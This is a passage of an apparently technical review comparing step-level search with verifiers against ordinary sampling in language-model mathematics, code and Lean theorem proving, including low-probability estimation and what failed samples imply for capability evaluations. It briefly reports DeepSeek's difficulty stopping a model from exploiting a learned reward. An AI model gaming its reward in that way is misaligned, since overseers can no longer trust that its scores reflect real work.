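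The baseline also has to be ordinary sampling from the same model. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, searching with a process reward model, was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets, but ordinary sampling from the small model might also close that gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) runs the same beam search on Qwen3-1.7B with different verifiers. With 12 continuations per prefix, the new verifier beat one trained only on final outcomes by 4.9% on two benchmarks, but search with the better verifier could still be less accurate than ordinary sampling.

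Best-of-N accuracy depends on both whether the samples include a right answer and whether the verifier picks it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks in one attempt. Eight attempts included a correct repair for 79.0% of the tasks (pass@8), and the paper's selection method returned a correct one for 76.4%. On two mathematics benchmarks, selection recovered 85% and 77% of the gap between one attempt and a perfect choice. A search that beats best-of-8 but not pass@8 may therefore have gained only from better selection. To test what the model can produce, researchers need to compare the search with pass@k, with k large enough that the samples use as much computation as the search.

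### An advantage that came from the prompt

A fair comparison of search with sampling requires the same prompts as well as equal computation. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on DisasterBench, where a model has to connect software tools into a workflow for disaster response. The task is planning, not mathematics, but the same mistake is possible in any comparison of the two methods.

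One experiment used an existing program for Monte Carlo tree search with four of its five kinds of reasoning move switched off. With the remaining move, the program prompted the model for a complete workflow. No request depended on an earlier one, so the program did not actually search a tree. With GPT-4o-mini and 32 attempts per task, it found a correct workflow for 153 of 183 tasks, while ordinary independent sampling found one for 139. Both used about 240,000 tokens per task, and the difference in the number of tasks solved was too large to attribute to chance.

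Chen and colleagues then ran independent sampling with the tree program's prompt. It found correct workflows for 154 tasks, so the prompt accounted for the tree program's whole advantage. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, independent sampling with that prompt found correct workflows for 160 tasks, and two runs of the tree program found them for 162 and 157.

The audit also included a search that did build on its earlier attempts. On GPT-4o-mini, it found correct workflows for 146 tasks, not significantly different from the 139 found by ordinary sampling. On Qwen3.5-9B, it found 147 in each of two runs, fewer than the 159 and 162 found by sampling. Chen and colleagues tested only one benchmark and two models, and the search branched differently on the two systems that served the models, so they don't conclude that adaptive tree search is ineffective in general.

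Several smaller details also affected the scores:

- **Cleaning up outputs.** A common procedure for repairing the format of workflows raised the tree program's count from 145 to 153 but left ordinary sampling at 139.
- **Random seeds.** A fixed seed reduced the variety of the samples. Removing it nearly doubled the number of distinct responses per task, from 2.03 to 3.96. The number of tasks with a correct workflow rose from 133 to 139, though chance could explain that rise.
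- **Hidden generation.** One pooled set of candidates appeared to cost 232,000 tokens per task. Counting everything the model had generated to produce it raised the cost to 414,000.

### Estimating the base model's chance of success

A search may solve a problem that sampling failed to solve. Showing that the base model would almost never have solved it requires an estimate of s, the total probability of all acceptable answers. The probability of the one text that the search found is much easier to compute, but it proves little, because a common solution can be worded in an unlikely way. For example, if a model solves a problem in half its attempts, a search might still choose, for each of 20 lines, a wording that the model uses only 5% of the time. The resulting text would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

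Counting failures gives a valid upper limit on s, but a low limit requires many samples. If all n samples fail, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that s is below one in a million takes about three million failed samples for each problem. At the average response length in Wu and colleagues' tests, 10,422 tokens, that is about 31 billion tokens.

Importance sampling can estimate a small probability with far fewer samples than direct sampling. The experimenter draws from a different distribution, in which successes are more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each success. The weight is the text's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the new distribution.

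In the 24 puzzle, the base model opens with 8 ÷ 3 once in a thousand attempts and then finishes correctly 30% of the time. If the new distribution uses that opening half the time and otherwise samples from the base model, about 15% of its samples succeed, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate of s is then 0.15 × 0.002 = 0.0003, which matches the true value of 0.001 × 0.3. A hundred samples would typically give an estimate within about 25% of the true value. Direct sampling would need roughly 59,000 samples for the same precision.

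The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested this approach on small language models with one, two and four layers, and described the experiments in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The model always outputs its most probable next token, and the task is to estimate how often a random input leads to a particular token. For each of eight kinds of input, ARC chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling has about a 48% chance of producing a token with probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, and less than a 0.01% chance of producing one with probability 10⁻⁹.

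ARC compared two versions of importance sampling. One changes the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to find the tokens that make the target more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together. The token-by-token version did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones.

ARC also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then extrapolates to the rare cases. This doesn't require finding any successes. Both versions of importance sampling were more accurate than the extrapolation methods, but importance sampling fails if nobody can find a success. ARC's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives a chosen output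 is infeasible, but estimating the output's probability is easy if one treats the function as random.

Applying these methods to mathematics would be a substantial extension. ARC varied the input, drawing its tokens independently, and looked at a single output token, a simplification it regards as unrealistic. Here the problem is fixed and the answer may run to thousands of tokens. A search could provide the new distribution, but only if the experimenter can compute the probability that the search produces each answer. That probability is difficult to compute for a beam search, which discards prefixes by comparing them with one another.

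Importance sampling can also make an ordinary success look much rarer than it is. Suppose the base model solves a problem by one route with probability 0.0003 and by another with probability 0.01. If the new distribution takes the second route only once in a million samples, a run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will then be about 0.0003, roughly 34 times too low. Estimates are correct on average over many runs, even though the typical run gives one that is too low. ARC's methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero. ARC's scoring rule also penalises a tenfold underestimate less than a tenfold overestimate (1.4 against 6.7), but an underestimate is more misleading when the claim is that search found something rare.

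A method with a guaranteed upper limit would avoid this problem. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's response to one prompt passes a check. The program keeps a tree of prefixes and repeatedly extends the most probable unresolved one. It checks each response once it is complete. The lower limit is the total probability of the responses that have passed, and the upper limit is one minus the total probability of those that have failed. Both limits are valid whenever the program stops.

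Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text, with models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. It certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based method did. Long mathematical solutions are much harder, because the probability is spread over so many texts. To show that s is below one in a million, the program would have to rule out responses with a total probability of at least 0.999999. If a typical solution has a probability of 10⁻²¹⁷, checking complete solutions one at a time will never reach that total. The method could work if the check can reject all solutions that share a short prefix at once, which again requires a reliable process verifier.

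### Search and sampling on easy and hard problems

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential comparison, found that the value of search depends on the difficulty of the problem. The researchers tested a Google PaLM 2 model on the MATH benchmark, with a process verifier trained on the model's own completions. They sorted the questions into five groups by how often the model solved them, and compared beam search with best-of-N at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations.

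Beam search consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth groups, which were of medium difficulty. On the two easiest groups, larger budgets made beam search worse. No method made much progress on the hardest group, where finding extremely improbable answers would matter most.

Snell and colleagues also chose the best strategy for each difficulty level. At small budgets, this nearly matched or exceeded best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation needed to estimate each question's difficulty, which can be much more than answering it takes. The result is evidence that search can reach some right answers with less computation, but not that sampling would almost never reach them. The comparison stopped at 256 generations, and best-of-N could fail to select a right answer it had sampled.

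Yu, Li and Wang avoided the selection problem by measuring coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and tested them on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and on 500 MATH questions. One verifier estimated future success and the other judged whether steps were correct. The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on the five MATH difficulty levels.

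| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future success | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Future success | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Step correctness | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Step correctness | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search was better at every difficulty level with one finished solution, although its lead was smallest on the hardest questions. It was worse at every level with 32 finished solutions, most of all on the harder questions. Its losses at levels 4 and 5 were generally even larger when the training data excluded the level being tested.

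The comparison favored search because it matched the number of finished solutions rather than the amount of text. Search drew eight candidates for every path it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as sampling for the same number of solutions. With the future-success verifier on MATH, repeated sampling had overtaken search by the time each method had produced four solutions. Since search improved as it kept more paths, four samples must have covered at least as many problems as search with one path, using about half the text. Much of search's early lead therefore disappears if both methods generate the same amount of text. Search still has an advantage if the user needs a single answer and has no way to choose among four.

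In most of the failed searches that Yu, Li and Wang examined, the verifier had discarded every prefix from which the model could still succeed. But they identified those prefixes by sampling 4 completions of each on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. If the model succeeds from a right prefix 1% of the time, 16 samples would include a success only about 15% of the time. Their analysis is informative about problems the model can solve fairly often, but this sampling would usually fail to identify the right prefix of an extremely improbable solution.

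### Tree search against eight whole answers

A broader comparison found no overall benefit from search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a process reward model of the same size on 23 mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy and the total amount of text generated.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
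|---|---|---|
| Best of eight whole answers | 72.7 | 82 |
| One prefix, best of 6 continuations at each step | 71.6 | 56 |
| One prefix, best of 20 continuations at each step | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam of four, ranked by total score | 71.9 | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |
| At least one right answer among eight (pass@8) | 79.8 | 82 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not differ significantly from best-of-8, but they generated about 2.6 and 11 times as much text, respectively. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, did much worse and reached a finished answer in only 53% of cases.

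The search that generated the least text used about a third less than best-of-8 and was 1.1 points less accurate. Sampling five or six whole answers would have used about as much text as this search, but Cinquin and colleagues did not report how accurate that would be, so the comparison doesn't establish a saving. Increasing the number of continuations drawn per step from 6 to 20 more than tripled the amount of text without improving accuracy. The researchers attribute the weak results to the verifier, whose scores predicted correctness less well early in a solution than near its end.

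The average for Monte Carlo tree search also depends heavily on one benchmark. On the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, their averages would be about equal, at 73.0% for tree search and 72.6% for best-of-8, although the two methods use very different amounts of compute.

The overall averages could hide a few problems that only search solved. A search that returns one answer per problem and solves more problems than eight samples do (pass@8) must have solved at least one that all eight samples got wrong. This happened on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, where the beam search ranked by total score solved 9, Monte Carlo tree search solved 8, and pass@8 was 7. On the 30 from 2025, tree search solved 7 and pass@8 was 6, but the same beam search solved only 5.

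These results come closest to showing that search solved problems that sampling did not, but they are weak evidence. The differences are only one or two problems, among many combinations of method and benchmark. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the beam search generated as much text as about 20 whole answers, and the tree search as much as about 87. If the model solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average, eight samples will all fail 66% of the time. Pass@20 or pass@87 might therefore have matched the searches, and the results give no reason to think that s was anywhere near one in a million.

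Cinquin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8, which removes many of the less likely tokens. Neither best-of-8 nor any of the searches could have found a solution that needed one of the removed tokens.

Other comparisons have been more favourable to search. For example, in Setlur and colleagues' test of progress scores, described earlier, beam search beat choosing among whole answers. The two methods used different verifiers, so some of the gain may have come from better scores rather than from checking prefixes. Still, the result suggests that the poor results in other tests are partly due to the process verifiers available rather than to a general weakness of search.

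### Tests on reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write long solutions in which they try ideas, check them and sometimes abandon them. This makes individual steps harder to score, because a wrong step may lead to a useful correction. It also means that a single sample already includes some search without an external verifier.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 listed process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define steps for general reasoning, to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and to stop the model from exploiting a learned reward. In tree search, there were far more possible continuations than in a game such as chess, and limiting how far each node could be expanded left the search stuck on inferior solutions. These attempts were mainly about training, and DeepSeek accepted that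 process rewards could help to rank answers or guide a search, and that tree search could improve answers when paired with a trained value model. The report is therefore evidence against using these methods to train a model repeatedly on its own search results, but weaker evidence about what a search can find with the weights fixed.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested beam search on several open-weight models. For R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the beam was wider than two. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, it stayed flat or declined. Wider beams generated more text, so they used more computation without improving accuracy. These results do not isolate the effect of a process verifier, because a beam that ranks prefixes by the model's own probabilities can also get worse as it widens.

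In the tests by Xu and colleagues described earlier, with Qwen3's extended reasoning mode turned off, Monte Carlo tree search did slightly worse than majority voting on AIME but better on competitive programming. Whether search helps therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model. However, majority voting is a weaker baseline for programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

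### What zero successes mean in a capability evaluation

Capability evaluations often ask a model to attempt a task many times and report how often it succeeds. Zero successes in k attempts limits the model's success rate under that sampling procedure, but a step-level search that uses the same model could still have a higher success rate.

Suppose two models each have a 10⁻²⁰ probability of solving a problem with 20 necessary steps in one attempt. The first has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. The second always gets 19 steps right but has a 10⁻²⁰ chance on the remaining one. Both would almost certainly fail in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier for each step, the first model would solve the problem in about 200 draws, while the second would need about 10²⁰. Pass@k is the same for both models, so it doesn't show that the first is much closer to solving the problem.

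The Nᵀ limit on selection doesn't restore a useful bound. After 8,192 failures, s could still be as high as 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. With five candidates at each of 20 steps, the limit on search is 5²⁰ times that, which is far above 1 and so rules nothing out. The same would be true after a million failures.

Hariri and colleagues recommend evaluating the model, prompt, sampling settings, search procedure, verifier, budget and stopping rule together as one system. By this standard, an evaluator can report that the model failed in 8,192 samples, but cannot conclude from this that the model is unable to solve the problem. To make a claim about search, the evaluator has to run a search and report which verifier guided it.

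An evaluator who has a correct solution can also measure how difficult each step is for the model. One way is to cut the solution after each step, draw 100 continuations from each prefix, and count how many contain an acceptable next step in any wording. A 20-step solution takes 2,000 draws. If about ten of the 100 continuations are acceptable at every step, a good process verifier could guide the model through the whole solution, even if the model never solves the problem unaided. If none is acceptable at some step, the 95% upper limit on that step's probability is about 3%, so the evaluator would need more draws to tell whether the step is rare.

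This test covers only one route to the answer. Even if the model would almost never sample one of the steps in that route, another route may be easy, so a poor result doesn't prove that search would fail. A good result depends on having a verifier that can recognise the right steps without seeing the solution. In the mathematics tests above, learned verifiers were often too inaccurate for search to beat sampling with the same amount of compute. That limit can change after an evaluation, because someone can train a better verifier without changing the model's weights.

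## Results where every step can be checked exactly

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Most recent work on proof search with language models uses one called Lean. Because Lean checks every step, a search can discard invalid ones, and a finished proof needs no learned verifier. But a valid step may not lead to a complete proof, so the search needs another way to choose among valid steps.

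### A proof in three tactics

Suppose the statement to prove is "if p, then p or q". The model enters commands called tactics, and after each one Lean returns the goals that remain:

1. `intro h` assumes p and names the assumption h. The remaining goal is "p or q".
2. `left` chooses to prove the left half. The remaining goal is p.
3. `exact h` gives the assumption h as the proof of p. No goals remain.

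If the model proposes `exact h` as the second tactic, Lean rejects it, because h proves p and the goal is "p or q". If the model proposes `right`, Lean accepts it and changes the goal to q. Like the line 8 × 3 = 24 in the number puzzle, this step is valid but not promising. A proof of q would be enough, but q doesn't follow from p, so no later tactic can finish the proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that tactics build a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean's kernel then checks that term. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the resulting proofs as reliable as the axioms. That is true of the formal statement, but if someone translated the original problem into Lean incorrectly, a correct proof establishes a different statement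 from the one intended.

Removing invalid steps still leaves a very large search. If the model proposes ten tactics at each state and Lean accepts three of them, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, valid prefixes of 20 tactics. The search therefore also requires a way to choose which prefixes to extend.

Lean certifies progress only when the search finishes a goal. Some tactics split a goal into several independent ones, and the search can prove each separately and keep the finished proofs. If a proof of 20 tactics splits into four independent goals of five tactics each, and the model proposes the right tactic a tenth of the time, sampling whole proofs takes 10²⁰ attempts on average, while working on the goals one at a time takes about 400,000 short attempts, even with no guidance inside each goal. But if the split produces a false goal, the proofs of the other three are useless.

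### From GPT-f to AlphaProof

Researchers have combined language models with tactic-by-tactic search since at least 2020, when OpenAI built GPT-f for a formal language called Metamath. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) describes the work that followed. Other researchers soon applied the approach to Lean, and a 2022 system trained its model repeatedly on proofs found by its own search. HyperTree Proof Search, also from 2022, adapted Monte Carlo tree search to tactics that replace one goal with several.

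Google DeepMind's AlphaProof extends this approach. Its central network, which has 3 billion parameters, takes the current Lean state and outputs a list of candidate tactics and a value. Because the reward is −1 for every tactic, this value estimates how many more tactics the proof needs, whereas the value function described earlier estimates the chance of success. When several goals remain, the value counts only the longest branch.

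This choice matters for improbable proofs. In the example of 20 steps with a one-in-ten chance each, the chance of success rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 1 along the right path, while the number of tactics left falls from 20 to 0. The network still has to recognise the right path, but it doesn't have to learn that entirely from its own successes, because Hubert and colleagues first trained it on about 300,000 state-tactic pairs from human-written proofs. This gave it initial estimates of difficulty.

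The system then tried to prove or disprove statements from a set of about 80 million, which another model had produced by translating about a million problems into Lean. This stage took around 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip). The network learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean verified.

During a search, AlphaProof samples tactics from the network and samples more along the most important paths, so it can find a rare tactic there that the first samples missed.

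At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver-medal score, though the computation took days.

### More search and more training

Hubert and colleagues tested two ways of using more computation on a problem, one of which was to increase the search budget. Raising it from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a 360-fold increase, increased the share of problems solved by over 10 percentage points on both past IMO problems and a set of undergraduate competition problems. More search therefore produced proofs that the same network had not found with less. The result doesn't show how improbable those proofs were under ordinary sampling.

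The other method keeps training the network while it works on the problem. AlphaProof generates variants of the target, such as simplifications and generalisations, and learns from its attempts to prove them. This raised the share of problems solved on each benchmark by 15 percentage points over the 12-hour search.

The extra training used far more computation, up to hundreds of TPU-days per problem. If search had continued to gain about 4 points for each tenfold increase in computation, 100 to 500 TPU-days of search would have added roughly 9 to 12 points. Training on variants therefore probably helped more than the same amount of extra search would have, but by much less than 15 points.

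Tree search can use only the tactics that the network proposes, while training changes the network's weights and might make a one-in-a-million tactic common. Training also changes the value estimates, so the 15-point gain doesn't show whether the earlier searches lacked the right tactic or ranked it too low. And because the weights changed, the gain isn't evidence about what search can find with a fixed base model.

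The main training stage indicates more clearly how much the proposals and values matter. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 rounds of tree search. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. All versions shared one exact checker.

### Whole proofs and agent loops

In many newer systems, the model writes a complete proof instead of searching over tactics, and Lean accepts the proof or returns errors. Yao notes that some recent trained provers replace explicit search with longer reasoning inside the model. Sampling many whole proofs independently is best-of-N with a perfect outcome verifier.

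An agent loop also gives the model Lean's error messages and lets it revise its attempt. The prompt then includes the earlier attempts, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues, so the limits on selection from a fixed distribution don't apply.

Yao compared an agent loop with tree search on 423 programming tasks. Each task gives a formal specification, and the model must write a Lean program and prove that it meets the specification. To prevent cheating, the test software rejects solutions that contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or that declare new axioms.

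In an initial test, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks with five attempts at each, no extended reasoning, and access to only its latest failed attempt and the errors. In the agent loop, it could reason before answering, search Lean's library of proved theorems, and refer to its whole history. It solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50.

The tree searches used a "parent" model to direct "subagents", which worked on the proof with the same tools. Yao tried two main designs. In the first, each node of the tree was a partial proof. The parent gave several subagents different advice and read their summaries. It could then continue from one of their partial proofs or return to an earlier one. In the second, each node was a subagent's full history, including its library searches and failed attempts. The parent could continue that history or start a new branch.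 In early versions, new branches began with only the parent's advice, but in the final version they could inherit an earlier subagent's history.

The table gives the percentage of tasks GPT-5.4 solved. The call counts include calls made by the parent, and the token counts exclude text that the model reread.

| Method | 10 calls | 20 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls | Tokens per task at 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
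| Agent loop | 60.3 | 79.7 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 52,000 |
| Tree of partial proofs | 43.7 | 51.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 | 75,000 |
| Tree of histories, new branches start afresh | 55.8 | 67.8 | 76.1 | 81.8 | 57,000 |
| Tree of histories, new branches can inherit | 56.5 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 88.2 | 55,000 |

The agent loop solved the most tasks at every budget in the table. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the gap at 50 calls was narrower, with the loop solving 57.0% of tasks and the best tree search solving 54.8%.

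The tree of partial proofs failed. A partial proof contains everything that logically matters for finishing the task, but the subagents that received one had no record of earlier library searches, so they repeated them. In the first round, they made about 11.5 searches per proof attempt, compared with 5.3 in the first ten calls of the agent loop. Each subagent submitted only about one attempt in its five turns. The chance that a model finishes a proof therefore depends on its whole prompt, not just the remaining goals.

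Tree search did better at first on the hardest group, 62 tasks involving arithmetic on very large numbers. After about 100,000 tokens per task, its final version had solved 51.6% of them, while the agent loop had solved 32.3% after 94,000 tokens. The loop overtook it at about 120,000 tokens and finished at 87.1%, compared with 72.6% for tree search. Yao suggests that starting new branches helps the model abandon a bad strategy, while switching between branches interrupts the long series of corrections that the hardest tasks need.

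These results don't settle whether tactic-level search is better than writing whole proofs. Yao's trees branched on partial proofs or histories, and a general-purpose model read these and chose among them. AlphaProof instead branches on single tactics and has a value network trained on millions of problems. The benchmark also left little room for tree search to improve on the agent loop, which failed on only 21 tasks. The overall solve rates don't show whether tree search solved any of those 21.

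The large-number tasks also show that results after only a few calls can be misleading. After 20 calls, the agent loop had not yet solved 42 of the 62 tasks. By the fiftieth call, it had solved 34 of those 42 with the same model and no tree search.

### A wider beam that solved fewer problems

A study of entropy inequalities shows more directly what happens when a search has an exact step checker but only a rough measure of progress. The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty in a random quantity X, and H(X,Y) measures the uncertainty in X and Y together. Suppose the task is to prove that

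2H(X,Y) − H(X) − H(Y) ≥ 0

Each step subtracts an expression known never to be negative. Subtracting H(X,Y) − H(X) leaves H(X,Y) − H(Y), which is also never negative. Subtracting that leaves zero, which completes the proof.

Another valid first step is to subtract the mutual information of X and Y, H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), which is also never negative. But that leaves 3H(X,Y) − 2H(X) − 2H(Y), which is negative if X and Y are always equal and their value is uncertain. The remaining inequality is false, so the search can't finish the proof from there.

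In *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities*, Wong, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model to propose such steps. A program checked each step exactly, and a beam search ranked the results by the total size of their negative coefficients, favoring lower totals. In the example, this total is 2 at the start, 1 after the useful step and 4 after the dead end.

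With this search, the model proved 51 of 60 test inequalities involving 10 to 15 variables. GPT-5.5 proved one of them when asked for a whole proof, but it had neither the fine-tuning nor the step-by-step search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. Wong and colleagues do not report how often the fine-tuned model completes a proof by ordinary sampling, so their results give no estimate of s.

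They varied the search settings on 30 inequalities chosen to be difficult. The main results were:

| Beam width | Proposals per prefix | Maximum steps | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 20 | 9 |
| 32 | 4 | 24 | 14 |
| 32 | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| 32 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| 64 | 6 | 24 | 10 |

Widening the beam from 32 to 64 reduced the number solved from 16 to 10, and drawing eight proposals instead of six reduced it to 12. The failed searches at the larger settings ended before reaching their time or size limits. Wong and colleagues found that these searches made almost no progress and produced many near-duplicates, such as terms that differed only in their coefficients. In a fixed-width beam, descendants of the extra prefixes can displace a prefix that a narrower beam would have kept.

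The size of the drop is uncertain. If the two sets of 30 results were independent samples with the same underlying success rate, a gap of at least six in either direction would occur about one time in seven. The setting that solved 16 was also the best of those tried on these problems, so its result may be partly luck. But both ways of enlarging the search reduced the number solved, and the near-duplicates are a plausible reason.

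The evidence that the ranking matters is much stronger. On 30 easier problems, replacing the score with random numbers cut the number solved from 25 to 7, with the same checker and model. The problems that random ranking still solved had small search trees.

For problems with at most nine variables, Wong and colleagues also used a stricter check. They used a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to determine whether the remaining inequality was still provable, and the search discarded it if not. This test detects dead ends exactly, but using it made little difference to accuracy. One likely reason is that a prefix can remain provable while the search makes negligible progress. The test also works only on problems small enough for linear programming to solve without a language model.

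The quality of the proposals also limits the search. When Wong and colleagues used general-purpose models in the same beam search, DeepSeek V3.2 solved one of five small problems and GPT-5.4-mini solved none. The two models produced between 45 and 300 incorrectly formatted proposals per run, and some of their other proposals led to dead ends.

A larger model didn't clearly help. Wong and colleagues report that a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 14 problems in the difficult set, compared with 9 for the smaller model. They say both models used the same search settings, but the 9 matches the smaller model's result with a narrower beam and fewer proposals. With the settings they name for the comparison, the smaller model had solved 16.

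### Checking prefixes as the model writes

The theorems by Botta and colleagues described earlier assume an exact process verifier, but their main experiments use a learned one. It is a single linear layer that estimates from the language model's internal activations whether the text so far is correct. If it rejects a prefix, the search deletes the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable choices, and continues. The search can do this only a limited number of times.

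In the first experiment, Botta and colleagues trained a small language model to write balanced sequences of round and square brackets. Square brackets were rare in training, and the model occasionally made mistakes on prompts containing many of them. They found those mistakes with an exact grammar checker and trained the verifier on 792 labelled strings.

The next test used prefixes from which the model had made a mistake on the very next token. Ordinary sampling completed 33.1% of these correctly, while sampling with the learned verifier and up to four deletions of six tokens each completed 92.1%. On 10,000 new prompts with many square brackets, up to four deletions of four tokens reduced the average number of errors from 462 to 200. With top-p sampling at 0.9, which already removes many unlikely tokens, the average fell from 240 to 179.

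In a separate test on the difficult prefixes, without the learned verifier, accuracy rose from 36.6% when the search deleted one token before continuing to 79.0% when it deleted eight. All these prefixes were still valid, so an exact grammar check would have passed them. But the model was likely to fail when continuing from them, and it did better after replacing more of the unusual text.

In the second experiment, Botta and colleagues had CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters, write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. They also tried an exact, rule-based verifier in place of the learned one. The score is the number of distinct correct test cases divided by the number requested.

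| Method | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.660 | 0.042 |
| Random verifier | 0.663 | 0.027 |
| Learned verifier | 0.714 | 0.011 |
| Exact verifier | 0.719 | 0.022 |

The exact verifier was hardly better than the learned one, and Botta and colleagues suspect that the language model had become the main limitation. The improvement over ordinary sampling is also uncertain, because the gap of 0.054 is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

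Both experiments show that checking prefixes can correct errors, but neither tests a search for extremely unlikely answers. Ordinary sampling already completed more than 95% of the new bracket prompts correctly, and about two-thirds of the requested test cases were correct and distinct.

### Open problems

Some recent systems combine whole-proof writing with tactic search to attempt problems that mathematicians haven't solved. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes one of these, AlphaProof Nexus. Language-model agents write and edit proof sketches in Lean, and call AlphaProof to prove individual goals within them. Lean checks the proofs exactly, but the system still relies on ratings from other language-model agents to choose which unfinished sketches to develop.

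AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (about 2.5%) and 44 of 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (about 9%). *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, says that the system solved the Erdős problems autonomously. The counts don't show how much of the success came from tactic search, or how often the same models would have found the proofs by ordinary sampling.

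Models have also contributed to research mathematics without a search over checked steps. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists an August 2026 proof of Crouzeix's conjecture, a statement about functions of matrices, by Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger. In their disclosure, they credit GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and suggesting a useful lead, and state that they developed, verified and wrote the final proof themselves.

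Earlier claims about AI solutions to open problems led to disputes over whether the models had proved the results or merely retrieved them. A formal proof doesn't settle this question, although *LeanMarathon* argues that it does. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it would also accept one copied from an old paper.

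## Whether recombining a model's own steps yields new knowledge

If a search finds a correct proof that nobody has written before, the model cannot have copied it. One can still argue that the search added nothing, because the model proposed every step. On this view, search only reweights the model's outputs, making some more probable but adding none that had probability zero. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a similar dispute about reinforcement learning, which some researchers think mainly amplifies what a model could already do.

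### The reweighting argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The base model sampled every step of the answer, so it gave each step a probability above zero.
2. An answer's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the whole answer had a probability above zero before the search began.
3. The verifier can only choose among steps that the model proposes, so the search cannot return an output that had probability zero.
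4. Therefore the answer was already in the model, and the search added nothing.

The premises are true of any search that only extends prefixes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a related result, that if the model has no chance of proposing a useful step in some share of cases, the failure rate never falls below that share, however many samples the search draws. Splicing breaks the first premise, because the model did not sample the borrowed step after its new prefix. But an untruncated model still gives the spliced text some probability, so splicing does not take the search outside the model's literal support either.

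The conclusion follows from the premises only with the added assumption that a model already contains every output to which it gives a probability above zero. By that standard, a network with random weights contains every correct proof, and mathematicians add no knowledge when they write new theorems, because their alphabet already allows any text.

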